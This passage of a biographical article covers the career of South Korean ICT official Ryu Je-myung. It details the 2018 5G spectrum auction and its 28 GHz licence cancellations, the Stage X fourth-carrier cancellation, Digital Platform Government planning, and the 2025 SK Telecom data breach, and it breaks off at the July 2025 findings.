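# Ryu Je-myung: a career in South Korea's ICT administration, to Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT

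## Education, entry into the civil service and first posts, to 2016

Ryu Je-myung (also written Ryu Jemyung or Je Myung Ryu), a career official, is South Korea's Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT, in charge of information and communication technology (ICT) and artificial intelligence. President Lee Jae-myung appointed him in June 2025, after nearly three decades in government, most of them in ICT policy. He still held the office on 7 October 2026, when *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축* (홍, 2026) reported his speech to foreign ambassadors in Seoul.

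### How a career official rises

A career like Ryu's begins with a civil service examination. The South Korean civil service has nine grades, Grade 1 being the highest, and the state usually holds open examinations once a year for entry at Grades 9, 7 and 5. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *Recruitment in the Civil Service* describes this scheme, which dates in its present form from 1981. Someone who passes at Grade 5 skips the four grades below and needs only one promotion to reach the rank at which officials run a division.

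Ryu passed the Grade 5 test when it was still called the higher civil service examination, a name it had for decades until the government renamed it the Grade 5 open competitive examination in 2011. Candidates have needed no particular schooling or work experience since 1973, according to *대한민국 공무원의 역사는 여기에서 시작된다*, a history of the examinations from the Ministry of Personnel Management. The intake is small for a national administration. Financial News reported in *431 Pass Second Round of Grade 5 Open Recruitment* (2026) that 431 people passed the second round in September 2026.

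By 2013 Ryu was a division director, a Grade 4 post and the first in which an official runs a unit. Since 2015, candidates for such posts have had to pass a competency assessment. According to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Candidates for Director-level Positions*, they give a presentation, role-play a meeting with a subordinate or someone similar, and work through a director's in-tray while six evaluators watch. They need an average of 2.5 out of 5, or slightly less if they do well on at least two of the five competencies.

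Above the divisions are bureaus, each under a director general, and above the bureaus are offices, each under a deputy minister. Since July 2006 both ranks have belonged to the Senior Civil Service, a pool of about 1,500 officials that replaced Grades 1 to 3. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *What is the Senior Civil Service?* explains that the pool is meant to let a ministry choose from all its members, including those in other ministries, and pay them for the job they do rather than their seniority. Officials have to complete a training programme and another assessment to enter the pool. According to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Appointment and Persons with Appointment Authority*, ministers make appointments at Grades 3 to 5 on the president's behalf, but the president decides on promotion into the senior pool and dismissal from it.

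A vice minister ranks above all of these, directly below the minister, and is appointed by the president. Some career officials do reach the post. Lim, in *[Profile] Park Yoon-kyu, Director of Information and Communication Policy, Appointed as 2nd*, described how Park Yoon-kyu, an earlier Second Vice Minister, ran divisions, then the radio spectrum bureau, then the ministry's ICT policy office, before President Yoon Suk Yeol promoted him. Ryu passed the same year's examination as Park and later headed the same spectrum bureau.

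English versions of these careers don't clearly distinguish ranks. In Lim's profile, "director" refers to the head of a division, a bureau or an office, which are three different levels. The unit's name is a more reliable guide to seniority than the person's title.

### The bodies that held ICT policy

When Ryu joined the government, telecoms and digital industry belonged to the Ministry of Information and Communication, which existed from 1994 until the incoming government of Lee Myung-bak abolished it in February 2008. Telecoms regulation went to a new five-member body, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which also absorbed the old broadcasting regulator. The Korea Communications Commission's *Telecommunications Business Act* (2008), the main statute on phone and network companies, came into force in its amended form on 29 February 2008, the day the commission began work.

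The commission took over only some of ICT policy, and the Ministry of Knowledge Economy handled other parts, along with the post office, for the next five years. In March 2013, under President Park Geun-hye, the government reunited most of these responsibilities and combined them with science policy in the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. The KCC continued with a narrower remit. In July 2017 the ministry took its present name, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT).

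The 2013 merger brought together two groups of officials with different habits. 손 repeated the usual comparison of science policy to a marathon and ICT policy to a 100-metre sprint in *소비자 관점에서 이용자 편익 극대화되도록 통신정책 추진할 것*, a 2014 interview with the head of the ministry's telecoms policy bureau. In September 2013 the ministry made the heads of its science policy and telecoms policy bureaus swap jobs, which caused a stir in both groups.

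An official could therefore stay in one field for twenty years and work for four employers. Ryu's CV lists the Ministry of Information and Communication, the KCC, the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning and MSIT. Others of his generation have much the same list. A CV on the website of the ICT Polytech Institute of Korea, for an official who passed the examination eight years before Ryu, lists posts at the old ministry, at the KCC in 2010 and at the science and ICT ministry in 2013, with two spells at the presidential office. Ryu's moves outside the ICT administration were to the presidential office, South Korea's delegation at the OECD and, in 2018, the World Bank.

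### Education and year of entry

Ryu has a bachelor's degree in political science from Seoul National University and a master's in information systems management from Carnegie Mellon University. Asia Economy's *[Profile] Ryu Jemyung Appointed as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, the World Bank's *Je Myung Ryu* and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Je Myung Ryu* all list both degrees. None gives dates for them, so it is unclear whether he took the master's before or after he joined the government.

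It is unclear when Ryu entered the civil service. Asia Economy reports that he entered through the 37th higher civil service examination but gives no year. A CV from the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea (AmCham) lists that examination with the year 1996. According to Lim, however, Park Yoon-kyu passed the 37th examination in 1993. The numbering supports Lim's date. The official on the ICT Polytech Institute's website passed the 29th in 1985, so at one examination a year, the 37th would have been in 1993 and the 40th in 1996.

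So Ryu most likely started work in 1996. According to a biography from MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's annual trade fair, he had been an ICT policymaker for 28 years when he ran MSIT's Office of Network Policy. He took up that post in 2024, which also suggests a 1996 start. That leaves about three years between passing and starting work, which the biographies do not explain.

### Posts from the presidential office to the OECD

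Ryu's earliest post with any description was in the presidential office under Roh Moo-hyun, who was president from February 2003 to February 2008. Asia Economy lists Ryu as an administrative officer in the secretariat's personnel affairs office. This was a junior staff job that dealt with appointments across the government, not ICT.

Ryu's post in the President's Office is hard to date exactly. The AmCham CV places Ryu in finance management in 2006, presumably at the Ministry of Information and Communication, which also falls within Roh's five years as president. Asia Economy omits the finance job and gives no dates for the presidential one, so either could have come first. The World Bank and the Asia Pacific Foundation list the President's Office after the KCC, but that order cannot be chronological if Ryu served there under Roh, who left office a few days before the KCC was created. The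 two biographies probably list employers in no strict order.

In 2008 Ryu was in charge of technology policy at the new KCC. Asia Economy gives his title as head of the Technology Policy Team in the Broadcasting and Communications Convergence Policy Office. "Convergence" was the term used at the time for the overlap between telecoms and broadcasting, as television began to reach homes over the same networks as the internet. This overlap was much of the reason for having one commission for both.

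The following year he went to Paris as a counsellor at South Korea's permanent delegation to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where mostly rich countries compare policies and agree on common standards and statistics. Working parties of national officials do much of this work. The World Bank and the Asia Pacific Foundation both record that Ryu sat on the bureaus of two working parties. A bureau is the small group of delegates who steer a working party between meetings.

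One was the Working Party on Indicators for the Information Society, which dealt with how to measure the ICT industry and the use of computers and the internet so that figures could be compared across countries. The other, the Working Party on Communications Infrastructure and Services Policy, dealt with networks and the rules for the companies that run them. Both subjects were close to his work in Korea. Neither biography credits him with a particular decision or report.

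### Legal affairs, telecoms services and software

After Paris, Ryu moved into legal work. The AmCham CV has a single entry, for regulatory reform and legal affairs in 2013. Asia Economy lists two posts: head of the Legal Affairs Team at the KCC, then director of regulatory reform and legal affairs at the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. The ministry opened in March 2013, so he most likely began this work at the commission and continued it at the ministry. The titles suggest that both posts involved drafting and checking rules for the whole organisation rather than overseeing a particular industry.

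That changed in 2014, when he became director of the Telecommunications Service Policy Division, as his World Bank biography calls it. Asia Economy calls it the Telecommunications Usage System Division. The two names almost certainly refer to the same post, because Asia Economy's English text is machine-translated and the World Bank lists only one telecoms division. The second name is clumsier but more informative, since the job concerned the terms on which people buy and use phone and internet services.

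Kim Ju-han, then head of telecoms policy, said in the interview by 손 that the aim of the whole field was to get the greatest benefit for users, seen from the consumer's side. The Telecommunications Business Act also aimed for the "sound development" of the telecoms business. These aims could conflict in the work of a division that dealt with the terms of service, since a cheaper contract for the customer means less revenue for the operator that has to build the network.

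In 2016 Ryu took over the Software Policy Division. Software had become a government priority two years earlier. Soon after becoming minister in July 2014, Choi Yang-hee declared a "software-centred society", and each ministry got a plan for carrying it out. In 박's interview *기존 산업에는 SW 경쟁력 입히는 정책 펼 것*, Seo Seok-jin, the ministry's director general for software, summed up the slogan as a society that makes its living from software. The policy was to spread software through existing industries and public services as well as to support the companies that write it.

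The Software Policy Division's work included training. 미래창조과학부's *소프트웨어 중심사회를 이끌 제4기 마에스트로 탄생* (2014), a press release from the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning that lists the division as its contact, describes the Software Maestro programme. In July 2013 the programme's fourth round accepted 100 of 435 applicants and paired them with 48 mentors, of whom 44 were software developers and four were specialists in accounting, management, patents and law. After three stages of assessment, ten trainees received the final certificate in December 2014. The ministry expected them to start companies. These events preceded Ryu's time in the division, and his biographies list the software post but do not record what he decided there.

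### Dated list of posts

Dates up to 2016 come from the AmCham CV, except those marked as inferences in the table. Most later dates come from the Asia Pacific Foundation.

| Date | Post | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 (inferred) | Passes the 37th higher civil service examination | – |
| 1996 (probable year of entry) | Enters the civil service | Probably the Ministry of Information and Communication |
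| Between 2003 and 2008 | Administrative officer, personnel affairs | Presidential office under Roh Moo-hyun |
| 2006 | Finance management | Probably the Ministry of Information and Communication |
| 2008 | Head, Technology Policy Team | Korea Communications Commission |
| 2009 | Counsellor | Permanent Delegation to the OECD, Paris |
| By early 2013 (inferred) | Head, Legal Affairs Team | Korea Communications Commission |
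| 2013 | Director, regulatory reform and legal affairs | Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning |
| 2014 | Director, Telecommunications Service Policy Division | Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning |
| 2016 | Director, Software Policy Division | Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning |
| In post by June 2018 | Director general, Radio Policy Bureau | MSIT |
| August 2018 | Senior Digital Development Specialist | World Bank |
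| September 2021 | Director general, Artificial Intelligence Policy Bureau | MSIT |
| December 2021 | Director general, ICT Industry Policy Bureau | MSIT |
| March 2022 | Head, Digital Platform Government Task Force | Presidential Transition Committee |
| August 2022 | Secretary-General | Digital Platform Government Promotion Office |
| 2024 | Deputy minister, Office of Network Policy | MSIT |
| June 2025 | Second Vice Minister | MSIT |

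## Spectrum policy and the World Bank, 2017 to 2021

After the Software Policy Division, Ryu became director general of MSIT's Radio Policy Bureau. His biographies don't give a start date, but he was there in June 2018, when the ministry auctioned the first 5G frequencies. According to the World Bank, he oversaw the auction, the digital switchover and general spectrum management. The auction is the first decision in his career with a detailed public record, partly because he later co-wrote an account of it.

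### The Radio Policy Bureau and the two 5G bands

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so governments decide who may use which frequencies and for how long. In South Korea the Radio Policy Bureau makes and carries out this policy. According to *Entering the 5G Era* (Hong, Ryu and Lee, 2021), it has help from a policy institute for planning, two research bodies for engineering, the Korea Communications Agency for licensing and inspections, and a separate service that monitors the airwaves.

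The 2018 auction covered frequencies around 3.5 GHz and 28 GHz, neither of which Korean carriers had used for mobile service before. Higher-frequency signals travel shorter distances and are worse at getting around or through obstacles. A diagram in ministry slides published by ITU (2019), the UN's telecoms agency, shows buildings that a 28 GHz signal can't serve unless they have a base station inside. A 28 GHz network therefore needs many small stations close together.

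The 28 GHz band has room for wider channels, which carry more data. The ministry had 2,400 MHz to sell at 28 GHz, compared with 280 MHz at 3.5 GHz. The country's 2G, 3G and 4G services together used 410 MHz. The ministry meant 3.5 GHz for national coverage and 28 GHz for crowded places. KT, the second-largest carrier, had likewise spoken in 2017 of using 28 GHz for urban hot spots, according to Tomás in *South Korea sets reserve price for 5G frequencies at $3.1 billion*.

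### The June 2018 auction

The government had planned to assign 5G frequencies in mid-2019. It brought the date forward by more than a year because it wanted South Korea to have the world's first 5G service for smartphones.

Under the Radio Waves Act, the ministry has to hold an auction when demand exceeds the available spectrum. The alternative is a "beauty contest", in which officials compare the applicants' plans. Hong and colleagues describe a serious debate inside the bureau over which method to use, since there was more spectrum than the carriers wanted and its value was very uncertain. The bureau chose an auction after finding that carriers would compete for 3.5 GHz. The account doesn't give Ryu's position, and he may not yet have been in charge.

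The limit on how much spectrum each carrier could buy was more controversial than the price. SK Telecom, the market leader, wanted the amounts left to the market. KT and LG Uplus, the smallest of the three, wanted equal shares. The ministry set the limit at 100 MHz per carrier at 3.5 GHz and 1,000 MHz at 28 GHz, which was closer to what KT and LG Uplus had asked for.

It had originally planned to sell 300 MHz at 3.5 GHz, enough to give each of the three carriers the 100 MHz it wanted, but held back 20 MHz because of possible interference. There was no shortage at 28 GHz, where each carrier wanted 800 MHz and 2,400 MHz was on offer.

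The ministry divided the 3.5 GHz band into 28 blocks of 10 MHz, with a minimum price of 94.8 billion won per block, and the 28 GHz band into 24 blocks of 100 MHz, with a minimum of 25.9 billion won per block. The minimum prices added up to 2,654.4 billion won for the 3.5 GHz band and 621.6 billion won for the 28 GHz band, a total of 3,276 billion won, usually rounded to 3.3 trillion. Because nobody knew how the market for 28 GHz would develop, the ministry set that price as low as it could and made the licences last five years, compared with ten for 3.5 GHz.

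Officials also wanted to keep bids from rising too high, according to press reports cited in RCR Wireless News' *South Korea’s government aims to award spectrum in both 3.5GHz and 28GHz* (2018). The rules limited each bid increase to 1 percent and the first stage to 50 rounds.

The first stage was a clock auction, in which the price per block rises each round and carriers state how many blocks they want, until demand no longer exceeds supply. On Friday 15 June each carrier took eight blocks at 28 GHz for the opening price. The 3.5 GHz bidding ran into Monday. Jun reported in *SKT, KT win 100MHz in 3.5-GHz spectrum at 5G auction* that all three carriers asked for 100 MHz until the ninth round, when LG Uplus dropped to 80 MHz, apparently because of the cost. By then a block cost 96.8 billion won, only about 2 percent more than at the start.

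In the second stage the carriers made sealed bids for their exact position within each band. SK Telecom paid 250.5 billion won for the top of the 3.5 GHz band and LG Uplus paid 35.1 billion for the bottom, while KT got the middle for nothing extra. The carriers' final payments, in billions of won, were as follows:

| Carrier | 3.5 GHz bandwidth | 3.5 GHz, first stage | 3.5 GHz, position | 3.5 GHz total | 28 GHz total (800 MHz each) | Both bands |
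|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 100 MHz | 968.0 | 250.5 | 1,218.5 | 207.3 | 1,425.8 |
| KT | 100 MHz | 968.0 | 0 | 968.0 | 207.8 | 1,175.8 |
| LG Uplus | 80 MHz | 774.4 | 35.1 | 809.5 | 207.2 | 1,016.7 |
| Total | 280 MHz | 2,710.4 | 285.6 | 2,996.0 | 622.3 | 3,618.3 |

The total matches the 3,618.3 billion won in Converge Digest's *South Korea auctions 5G spectrum* (2018). Subtracting the 2,996 billion won for 3.5 GHz leaves 622.3 billion for 28 GHz, 0.7 billion above the minimum.

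The carriers paid 342.3 billion won more than the reserve price, including 286.3 billion for position in the band, where a place at the edge left room to expand. In 2022 the ministry put up for sale the 20 MHz it had held back, which was next to LG Uplus's frequencies. Lim calculated in *Will LGU+, Having Secured 5G Frequencies, Change the Rankings* that at the minimum price LG Uplus would have 100 MHz for a total of 961.6 billion won, less than either rival had paid. Both rivals objected, but LG Uplus got the frequencies that July.

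The carriers did not have to outbid each other for 28 GHz at the auction, so the price stayed at the level the ministry had set and gave little sign of what they thought the band was worth. Per megahertz per year of use, it was about a twentieth of the 3.5 GHz price.

### Two networks, one of them barely built

The licences also required each carrier to build 150,000 base stations at 3.5 GHz, including 22,500 within three years, and 100,000 at 28 GHz, including 15,000 within three years.

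All three carriers launched 5G for smartphones in April 2019, and by March 2021 each had more 3.5 GHz stations than it needed for 2023. But they had built only 91 stations between them at 28 GHz by then. There were 125 at the end of June 2021, six months before the deadline, according to Jo, in *\[Preview of Science and ICT Committee Audit②\] 5G '28GHz' Deployment Stalled*. The carriers later reported 5,059 to the ministry, about 11 percent of the 45,000 required. Lim, in *Consensus Growing on Need to Shift Policy for Underutilized 5G 28GHz*, broke this down into 1,868 for LG Uplus, 1,605 for SK Telecom and 1,586 for KT.

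The ministry announced the results of its formal review on 18 November 2022. The Korea Communications Agency had checked the carriers' reports and inspected sites, and a committee had then scored each network. All three carriers scored above 90 for 3.5 GHz. For 28 GHz, where a carrier scoring below 30 was to lose its licence, SK Telecom got 30.5, LG Uplus 28.9 and KT 27.3. The ministry therefore cancelled the 28 GHz licences of KT and LG Uplus, subject to a hearing, and shortened SK Telecom's by six months. K-ERC's *As for 5G 28GHz Spectrum, license duration reduced on SKT* (2022) reproduces the announcement.

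LG Uplus scored lower than SK Telecom even though it had built more 28 GHz stations. Cha reported in *5G 28GHz Base Station Deployment Lagging* that 60 percent of the assessment was quantitative, including the number of stations built, and 40 percent was based on the carriers' plans and explanations. LG Uplus's lower score probably came from the second part.

The two cancellations became final in December 2022, RCR Wireless News reported in *South Korea officially cancels 28 GHz licenses*. SK Telecom had until 31 May 2023 to reach 15,000 stations. It missed this target and lost its licence too, according to Langham and Wood's *mmWave spectrum developments in South Korea continue to be turbulent* (2024).

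### The auction's design, the carriers and the market

The ministry blamed the carriers. Clark reported in *Korea cancels 28GHz allocations over missed rollout targets* that Hong Jin-bae, the ministry's head of network policy, said they had tried to save on investment. The carriers had known the conditions when they bid, and the ministry said they had asked for at least 800 MHz each at 28 GHz. The ministry also pointed out that more than 50 smartphone models worldwide could use the band, yet Korean carriers sold none of them. The ministry had itself paid for pilot projects and tests.

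However, the same carriers had built about three times the required number of stations at 3.5 GHz, so they were willing to invest in 5G, but not in the 28 GHz band. KT blamed the shortfall on the band's physical limits. Politicians from both main parties had raised similar objections in 2021. Byeon Jae-il of the Democratic Party argued that forcing carriers to build a network no phone could use might raise customers' bills.

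Experience abroad supported the carriers' position more than the ministry acknowledged. The ministry cited Verizon in the United States, which expected to have 45,000 stations by the end of 2022, and Japan, where four operators had 22,000. But Lim reported in an article on the policy shift that Verizon's high-frequency service was available to its users less than 1 percent of the time, and that Japan had left 28 GHz out of its 5G coverage targets. Korean customers also had little reason to want 28 GHz service. Langham and Wood noted that most already got more than 400 megabits per second on the existing 5G network.

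The weakest part of the auction's design was the building requirement. In 2018 the ministry recognised that demand for 28 GHz was uncertain and adjusted the price and length of the licence to reflect this. But it still required each carrier to build 15,000 stations in three years, before anyone knew whether the band would have phones or customers. The low price also made the licences cheap to abandon, since the three together cost less than a tenth of what the carriers invested in their networks in 2020 alone.

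When the ministry offered the 28GHz band to a new operator in 2023, it required only 6,000 stations in three years. The minimum price fell to 74 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Government's 28GHz Revival... "Maybe It's an Obsession"*. A new operator needed easier terms than an established carrier, but such a large cut suggests that the ministry no longer thought the original target realistic. Stage X won the auction in January 2024.

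The carriers broke a commitment they had accepted, but the ministry probably should not have asked for it. As director general, Ryu shares responsibility for the auction his bureau ran. There is no record of who proposed the figure of 15,000 or whether he supported it. He left the bureau in August 2018, eight months before the 5G launch and more than four years before the review, so others were responsible for not revising the target as the problems became clear.

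### The World Bank and the 2021 note

Ryu was a Senior Digital Development Specialist in the World Bank's Digital Development Global Practice. The Asia Pacific Foundation dates this post to August 2018. The Bank's profile also mentions that date, but in a sentence that could refer to either the World Bank post or his job running the bureau. Only the World Bank post fits, since he was already running the bureau in June.

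His main documented work at the World Bank is the note its Korea office published in June 2021. He wrote it with Een-Kee Hong, a professor at Kyunghee University, and Elyse Jee Hyun Lee, a consultant at the Bank. The ministry and all three carriers supplied information. The note is therefore a well-informed account of the auction, but Ryu had been in charge of the auction himself.

It argues that even a country with a strong mobile industry needs the government to help start 5G. Companies hesitate to invest in networks before there are services to sell, and nobody develops services without a network. The Korean government tried to encourage both. It assigned frequencies early and offered a tax credit of 3 percent on 5G investment, with another 3 percent on any increase over the previous three years' average. It also required carriers to share some construction work, which the ministry expected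 to save between 400 billion and 1 trillion won over ten years.

To create demand, the government paid for trials in areas such as factories, drones and emergency medicine, and planned to use 5G in its own offices. These measures were part of the 5G+ Strategy, which it announced less than a week after the launch. The strategy's targets were 600,000 jobs and 73 billion dollars in exports by 2026.

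In early 2021, South Korea had more than 13 million 5G subscribers, about a fifth of all mobile subscriptions, and they generated 47 percent of mobile traffic. The average 5G customer used 23.4 gigabytes a month, against 8.3 for a customer on LTE, the 4G standard. 5G coverage reached 80 percent of Seoul's area but only 30 percent of six other large cities. By July 2022 there were 25.1 million 5G subscribers, a third of the total.

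5G took 19 months to reach 10 million subscribers, compared with 14 for 4G LTE. The carriers' investment rose by about half in 2019, to 9.6 trillion won, then fell to 8.28 trillion in 2020. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to the pandemic and report that some customers had brought a class action over poor service.

They draw six lessons for other countries:

- Set out a national plan for 5G as part of a wider economic strategy.
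- Build up the expertise to manage spectrum.
- Release frequencies in good time.
- Bring ministries and companies together.
- Fund trials.
- Check progress regularly.

They recommend that poorer countries start with a national vision, a long-term spectrum plan and partnerships with companies, since much of the rest takes money those countries may not have. They acknowledge that South Korea had unusual advantages, including densely populated cities and an advanced telecoms market.

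The note shows that these policies came before a fast launch, but it has no comparison to show how much they contributed. Competition between three wealthy carriers might have produced much of the same result. The note is also too generous about 28 GHz. Hong and colleagues present the sale of both bands together as a milestone and give the figure of 91 stations without discussing what had gone wrong. None of the six lessons covers the danger of requiring companies to build a network before a market for it exists, although the deadline was by then only months away.

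## AI policy, digital government and telecoms networks, 2021 to June 2025

In September 2021 Ryu became director general of MSIT's Artificial Intelligence Policy Bureau. He moved to the ICT Industry Policy Bureau in December, and by March 2022 he was working for the president-elect. By these dates, which come from the Asia Pacific Foundation, he spent about three months in each bureau.

### Two short posts at the ministry

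Both bureaus covered subjects that MSIT assigns to its Office of ICT Policy. That office makes policy on AI, software and data and supports newer industries such as blockchain and AI semiconductors, according to *Dohyun Kang*, the OECD's biography of the official who took over the office in August 2022.

Asia Economy credits Ryu with early work on AI development in 2021. But three months is little time to start a policy, and his biographies mention no strategy, budget or law from either bureau. He most likely spent both posts running programmes that others had begun.

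### Digital Platform Government

Yoon Suk Yeol promised a "Digital Platform Government" in January 2022, while campaigning for president. Under the plan, government bodies would share their data so that people no longer had to carry documents from one office to another. Companies would also be able to build services on the data. After Yoon won, Ryu led the task force on the plan in the Presidential Transition Committee, which prepares a new president's programme. In August 2022 he became head of the promotion office for the presidential committee that took over the work.

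Ryu ran the staff of the Digital Platform Government Committee, while its chairman, Koh Jean, and the other members decided on the plan. Koh signed *Korea's new innovation strategy* (Koh, 2023) as chairman, so Asia Economy's profile is wrong to call Ryu the head of the committee. Cha, in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*, calls Ryu head of its "promotion team", while Ryu's own biographies call him secretary-general of its promotion office. These are almost certainly translations of the same title.

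The committee began work on 2 September 2022. It had 19 members from outside government, including Koh, and four from inside: the ministers of finance, science and ICT, and the interior, and the head of the privacy regulator. Ha Jung-woo, then head of an AI laboratory at the internet company Naver, chaired the subcommittee on AI and data. He became the president's chief AI adviser in 2025, when Ryu became vice minister.

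By law the committee could only advise, but Ryu told reporters at the launch that Yoon did not want it to work that way in practice and had asked members to tell him directly about any obstacles. Ryu said the programme would change the government from the sole supplier of public services to a partner of citizens and companies. He said the staff would start with what they could do immediately, such as simplifying private health insurance claims and applications for new housing, though he acknowledged that some of this needed changes to the rules.

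The Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government had promised detailed plans by the end of March 2023 and presented its strategy to Yoon on 14 April. The committee's *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government* (2023) sets out three stages: public awareness in 2023, infrastructure in 2024 and full use from 2025. A shared "hub" would connect public and private data and give agencies access to large AI models. For 2023 the committee listed 26 projects, including a website for young adults and an AI assistant for welfare work, with a combined budget of 143.5 billion won.

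Most of the targets were for 2026:

- Bring 1,500 public services together in one place, with a single login.
- Notify people of 1,021 kinds of benefit they might be entitled to.
- Move 70 percent of the relevant government systems to cloud computing.
- Halve the government's use of paper.
- Save 2 trillion won by no longer asking people for documents.
- Reach 2 billion dollars in exports.

Some of these, such as the number of services, are easy to check, but others, such as a promise of "100% security", are not. It is unclear how many the government met. Ryu left in 2024, when, by the committee's timetable, the infrastructure was still being built, so his main contribution was to organise the plan and its early projects. Asia Economy credits him with laying the foundation for AI in administrative work. That is plausible as a description of the planning, but it is little evidence of what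 officials or citizens could use by the time he left.

### The Office of Network Policy

Ryu returned to MSIT in 2024 as deputy minister in charge of the Office of Network Policy, though his biographies do not give the month. Hong Jin-bae held the post in March 2023, when the ministry was already trying to bring in a new mobile carrier.

The office's work covered networks, their security and the companies that run them. One of its bureaus dealt with cyber security and network policy. The ministry also registered new telecoms operators and checked their plans for protecting customers. Smart City Korea's *Ieum 28th generation (5G) frequency band including 5 GHz band* describes one such case from Hong's time, in which a company received frequencies for a private 5G network at a factory.

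### Stage X and the fourth mobile carrier

The ministry wanted a fourth carrier to compete with the three that had long dominated the market, and the cancellations had left it with the 28 GHz band to reassign. In July 2023 it offered a newcomer up to 400 billion won in policy loans and cut the share of the licence fee due in the first year from 25 to 10 percent. Asia Economy reported that the three carriers would have to let the newcomer use their networks where it had none of its own.

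Three companies applied that December, including Stage X, a consortium led by Stage Five, which sold mobile service over other companies' networks and had separated from the internet company Kakao. Stage X won the auction on 31 January 2024 with a bid of 430.1 billion won, nearly six times the minimum price. The bid was about twice what each established carrier had paid in 2018 for the same amount of 28 GHz spectrum, although Stage X also got 20 MHz in the 700 MHz band.

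The price made the consortium's finances more important. Analysys Mason, a telecoms consultancy, put the bid at 325 million dollars and the planned network investment at another 460 million. Stage X's application listed capital of 205 billion won, which would have covered about a fifth of the total.

The documents Stage X submitted on 7 May to complete the allocation showed that it had not raised the full 205 billion won. According to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Cancels StageX 4th Telecom License*, only one of the six largest shareholders, Stage Five, had paid anything, and it had paid only part of its share. Two of the four smaller shareholders had not paid either. The ministry asked three times for proof of payment. Stage X answered that it would raise the rest by the third quarter, and that investors would complete the process once it had secured its status as a carrier.

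Kang Do-hyun, then Second Vice Minister, announced on 14 June that the ministry intended to cancel the award. He cited the missing capital and changes to the shareholders and their stakes that the ministry had not approved.

Stage X replied that its plan had clearly stated that the capital would be paid after the frequencies were allocated. Asia Economy reported that the company had added this passage on 4 January, when the ministry asked for more detail. Stage X saw no legal basis for a May deadline and said that four shareholders had paid, not three. The ministry answered that its legal advisers read the rules as requiring full payment by 7 May.

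An outside lawyer chaired the hearing on 27 June. Choi Byung-taek, head of the Radio Policy Bureau, represented the ministry, according to Asia Economy's *One Hour Longer Fourth Mobile Carrier Cancellation Hearing... StageX "Sufficient Explanation*. The ministry confirmed the cancellation on 31 July and arranged to return the 43 billion won that Stage X had paid. The company called the ministry's reading of the rules too strict and was considering legal action, according to Asia Economy's *StageX of 4th Telecom Failure "Shareholders Discussing Injunction and Compensation Lawsuit*.

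The ministry had good reason to doubt that Stage X could build a network, since most of its main shareholders had still put in no money more than three months after the auction. The ministry's case on the deadline was weaker. If the January plan did put payment after the allocation, officials should have objected before they let Stage X bid. The ministry's later changes suggest the rules had been unclear. In January 2025 it decided to specify a minimum capital for new carriers and to let companies propose the frequencies they wanted, as Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT* reported. It would look for a fourth carrier again only when a company was willing to become one.

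According to Daum's *Gov't hangs up on Stage X's bid to become fourth mobile carrier*, this was the government's eighth failed attempt to bring in a fourth carrier. Ryu had no recorded part in the auction or the cancellation. The January 2025 change came while he ran the network office, but it is unclear how much he shaped it.

### The SK Telecom breach

Ryu's part in the SK Telecom case is much better documented. On 18 April 2025 the company noticed unusually large amounts of data leaving its network. It reported this to the Korea Internet and Security Agency on 20 April, although the law required a report within 24 hours. The Korea Times (2025) reported that customers rushed to replace their SIM cards.

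The attackers had taken the data that identify a SIM card to the network, including phone numbers and IMSIs, the numbers that identify each subscriber. The danger was that someone could copy a customer's SIM, use it in another phone and receive that customer's calls and messages. The network can also check the IMEI, the number that identifies the phone itself, because a copied SIM would normally be in a different phone. The main public worry therefore became whether the attackers had IMEIs too.

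The ministry ordered SK Telecom to preserve its data, sent experts to the company and formed an investigation team of officials and outside specialists. The team published its findings in three stages:

| Date | Infected servers found | Types of malware | Finding on IMEIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | 5 | 4 | No leak |
| 19 May 2025 | 23 | 25 | 291,831 stored on infected servers; leak not ruled out |
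| 4 July 2025 | 28 | 33 | No sign of a leak in the period with logs |

In April the ministry reassured customers by saying that no IMEIs had leaked, and advised them to sign up for SK Telecom's free SIM protection service (MLex, *South Korea urges USIM protection after SK Telecom breach*, 2025). The May findings undermined that reassurance. Investigators found no leak between December 2024 and 24 April 2025, but there were no firewall logs for the previous two and a half years, so they could not tell what had left the network in that period.

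Choi Woo-hyuk, the director general for cyber security, presented these findings on 19 May. He put the leak at 9.82 gigabytes and nearly 27 million IMSIs. That was more than SK Telecom's roughly 25 million subscribers because smart watches and other connected devices also have IMSIs (Kan, 2025, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in SK Telecom data breach*).

Ryu answered the concern about copied phones. According to The Korea Times' *27 mil. user records leaked in SK Telecom data breach* (2025), he said manufacturers had told the government that nobody could clone a phone from its IMEI alone. Even if someone did, he said, SK Telecom's improved fraud detection would keep the copy off the network. He added that no system was completely safe and that the ministry had asked the company to prepare compensation.

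The first part of his answer depended on the manufacturers, and the second on a company whose security had just failed. Still, by July the investigators had found no harm from copied SIMs. The April reassurance was harder to defend, because the ministry gave it when its team had found only five of the 28 infected servers.

Lawmakers from the Democratic Party and a smaller opposition party called the government's response incompetent and demanded the minister's resignation, according to Asia Economy's *Democratic and Innovation Parties*. Ryu had said at the May briefing that the attack required far more sophisticated analysis than earlier ones, and that the team was working with "the utmost intensity". The difficulty of the analysis explains why the number of infected servers kept rising, but it does not explain the ministry's confidence in April.

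Customers also wanted to know whether they could leave SK Telecom without paying an early termination fee. On 9 May the minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the ministry could decide only after the investigation ended, probably in late June. Four law firms had already given opinions, but Asia Economy's *Minister Yoo Sangim* reported that he thought the question of liability needed more study.

### The July 2025 findings and the fee waiver

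Ryu presented the final results on 4 July, five days after he became Second Vice Minister. The results came after six rounds of checks on all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*, 2025).

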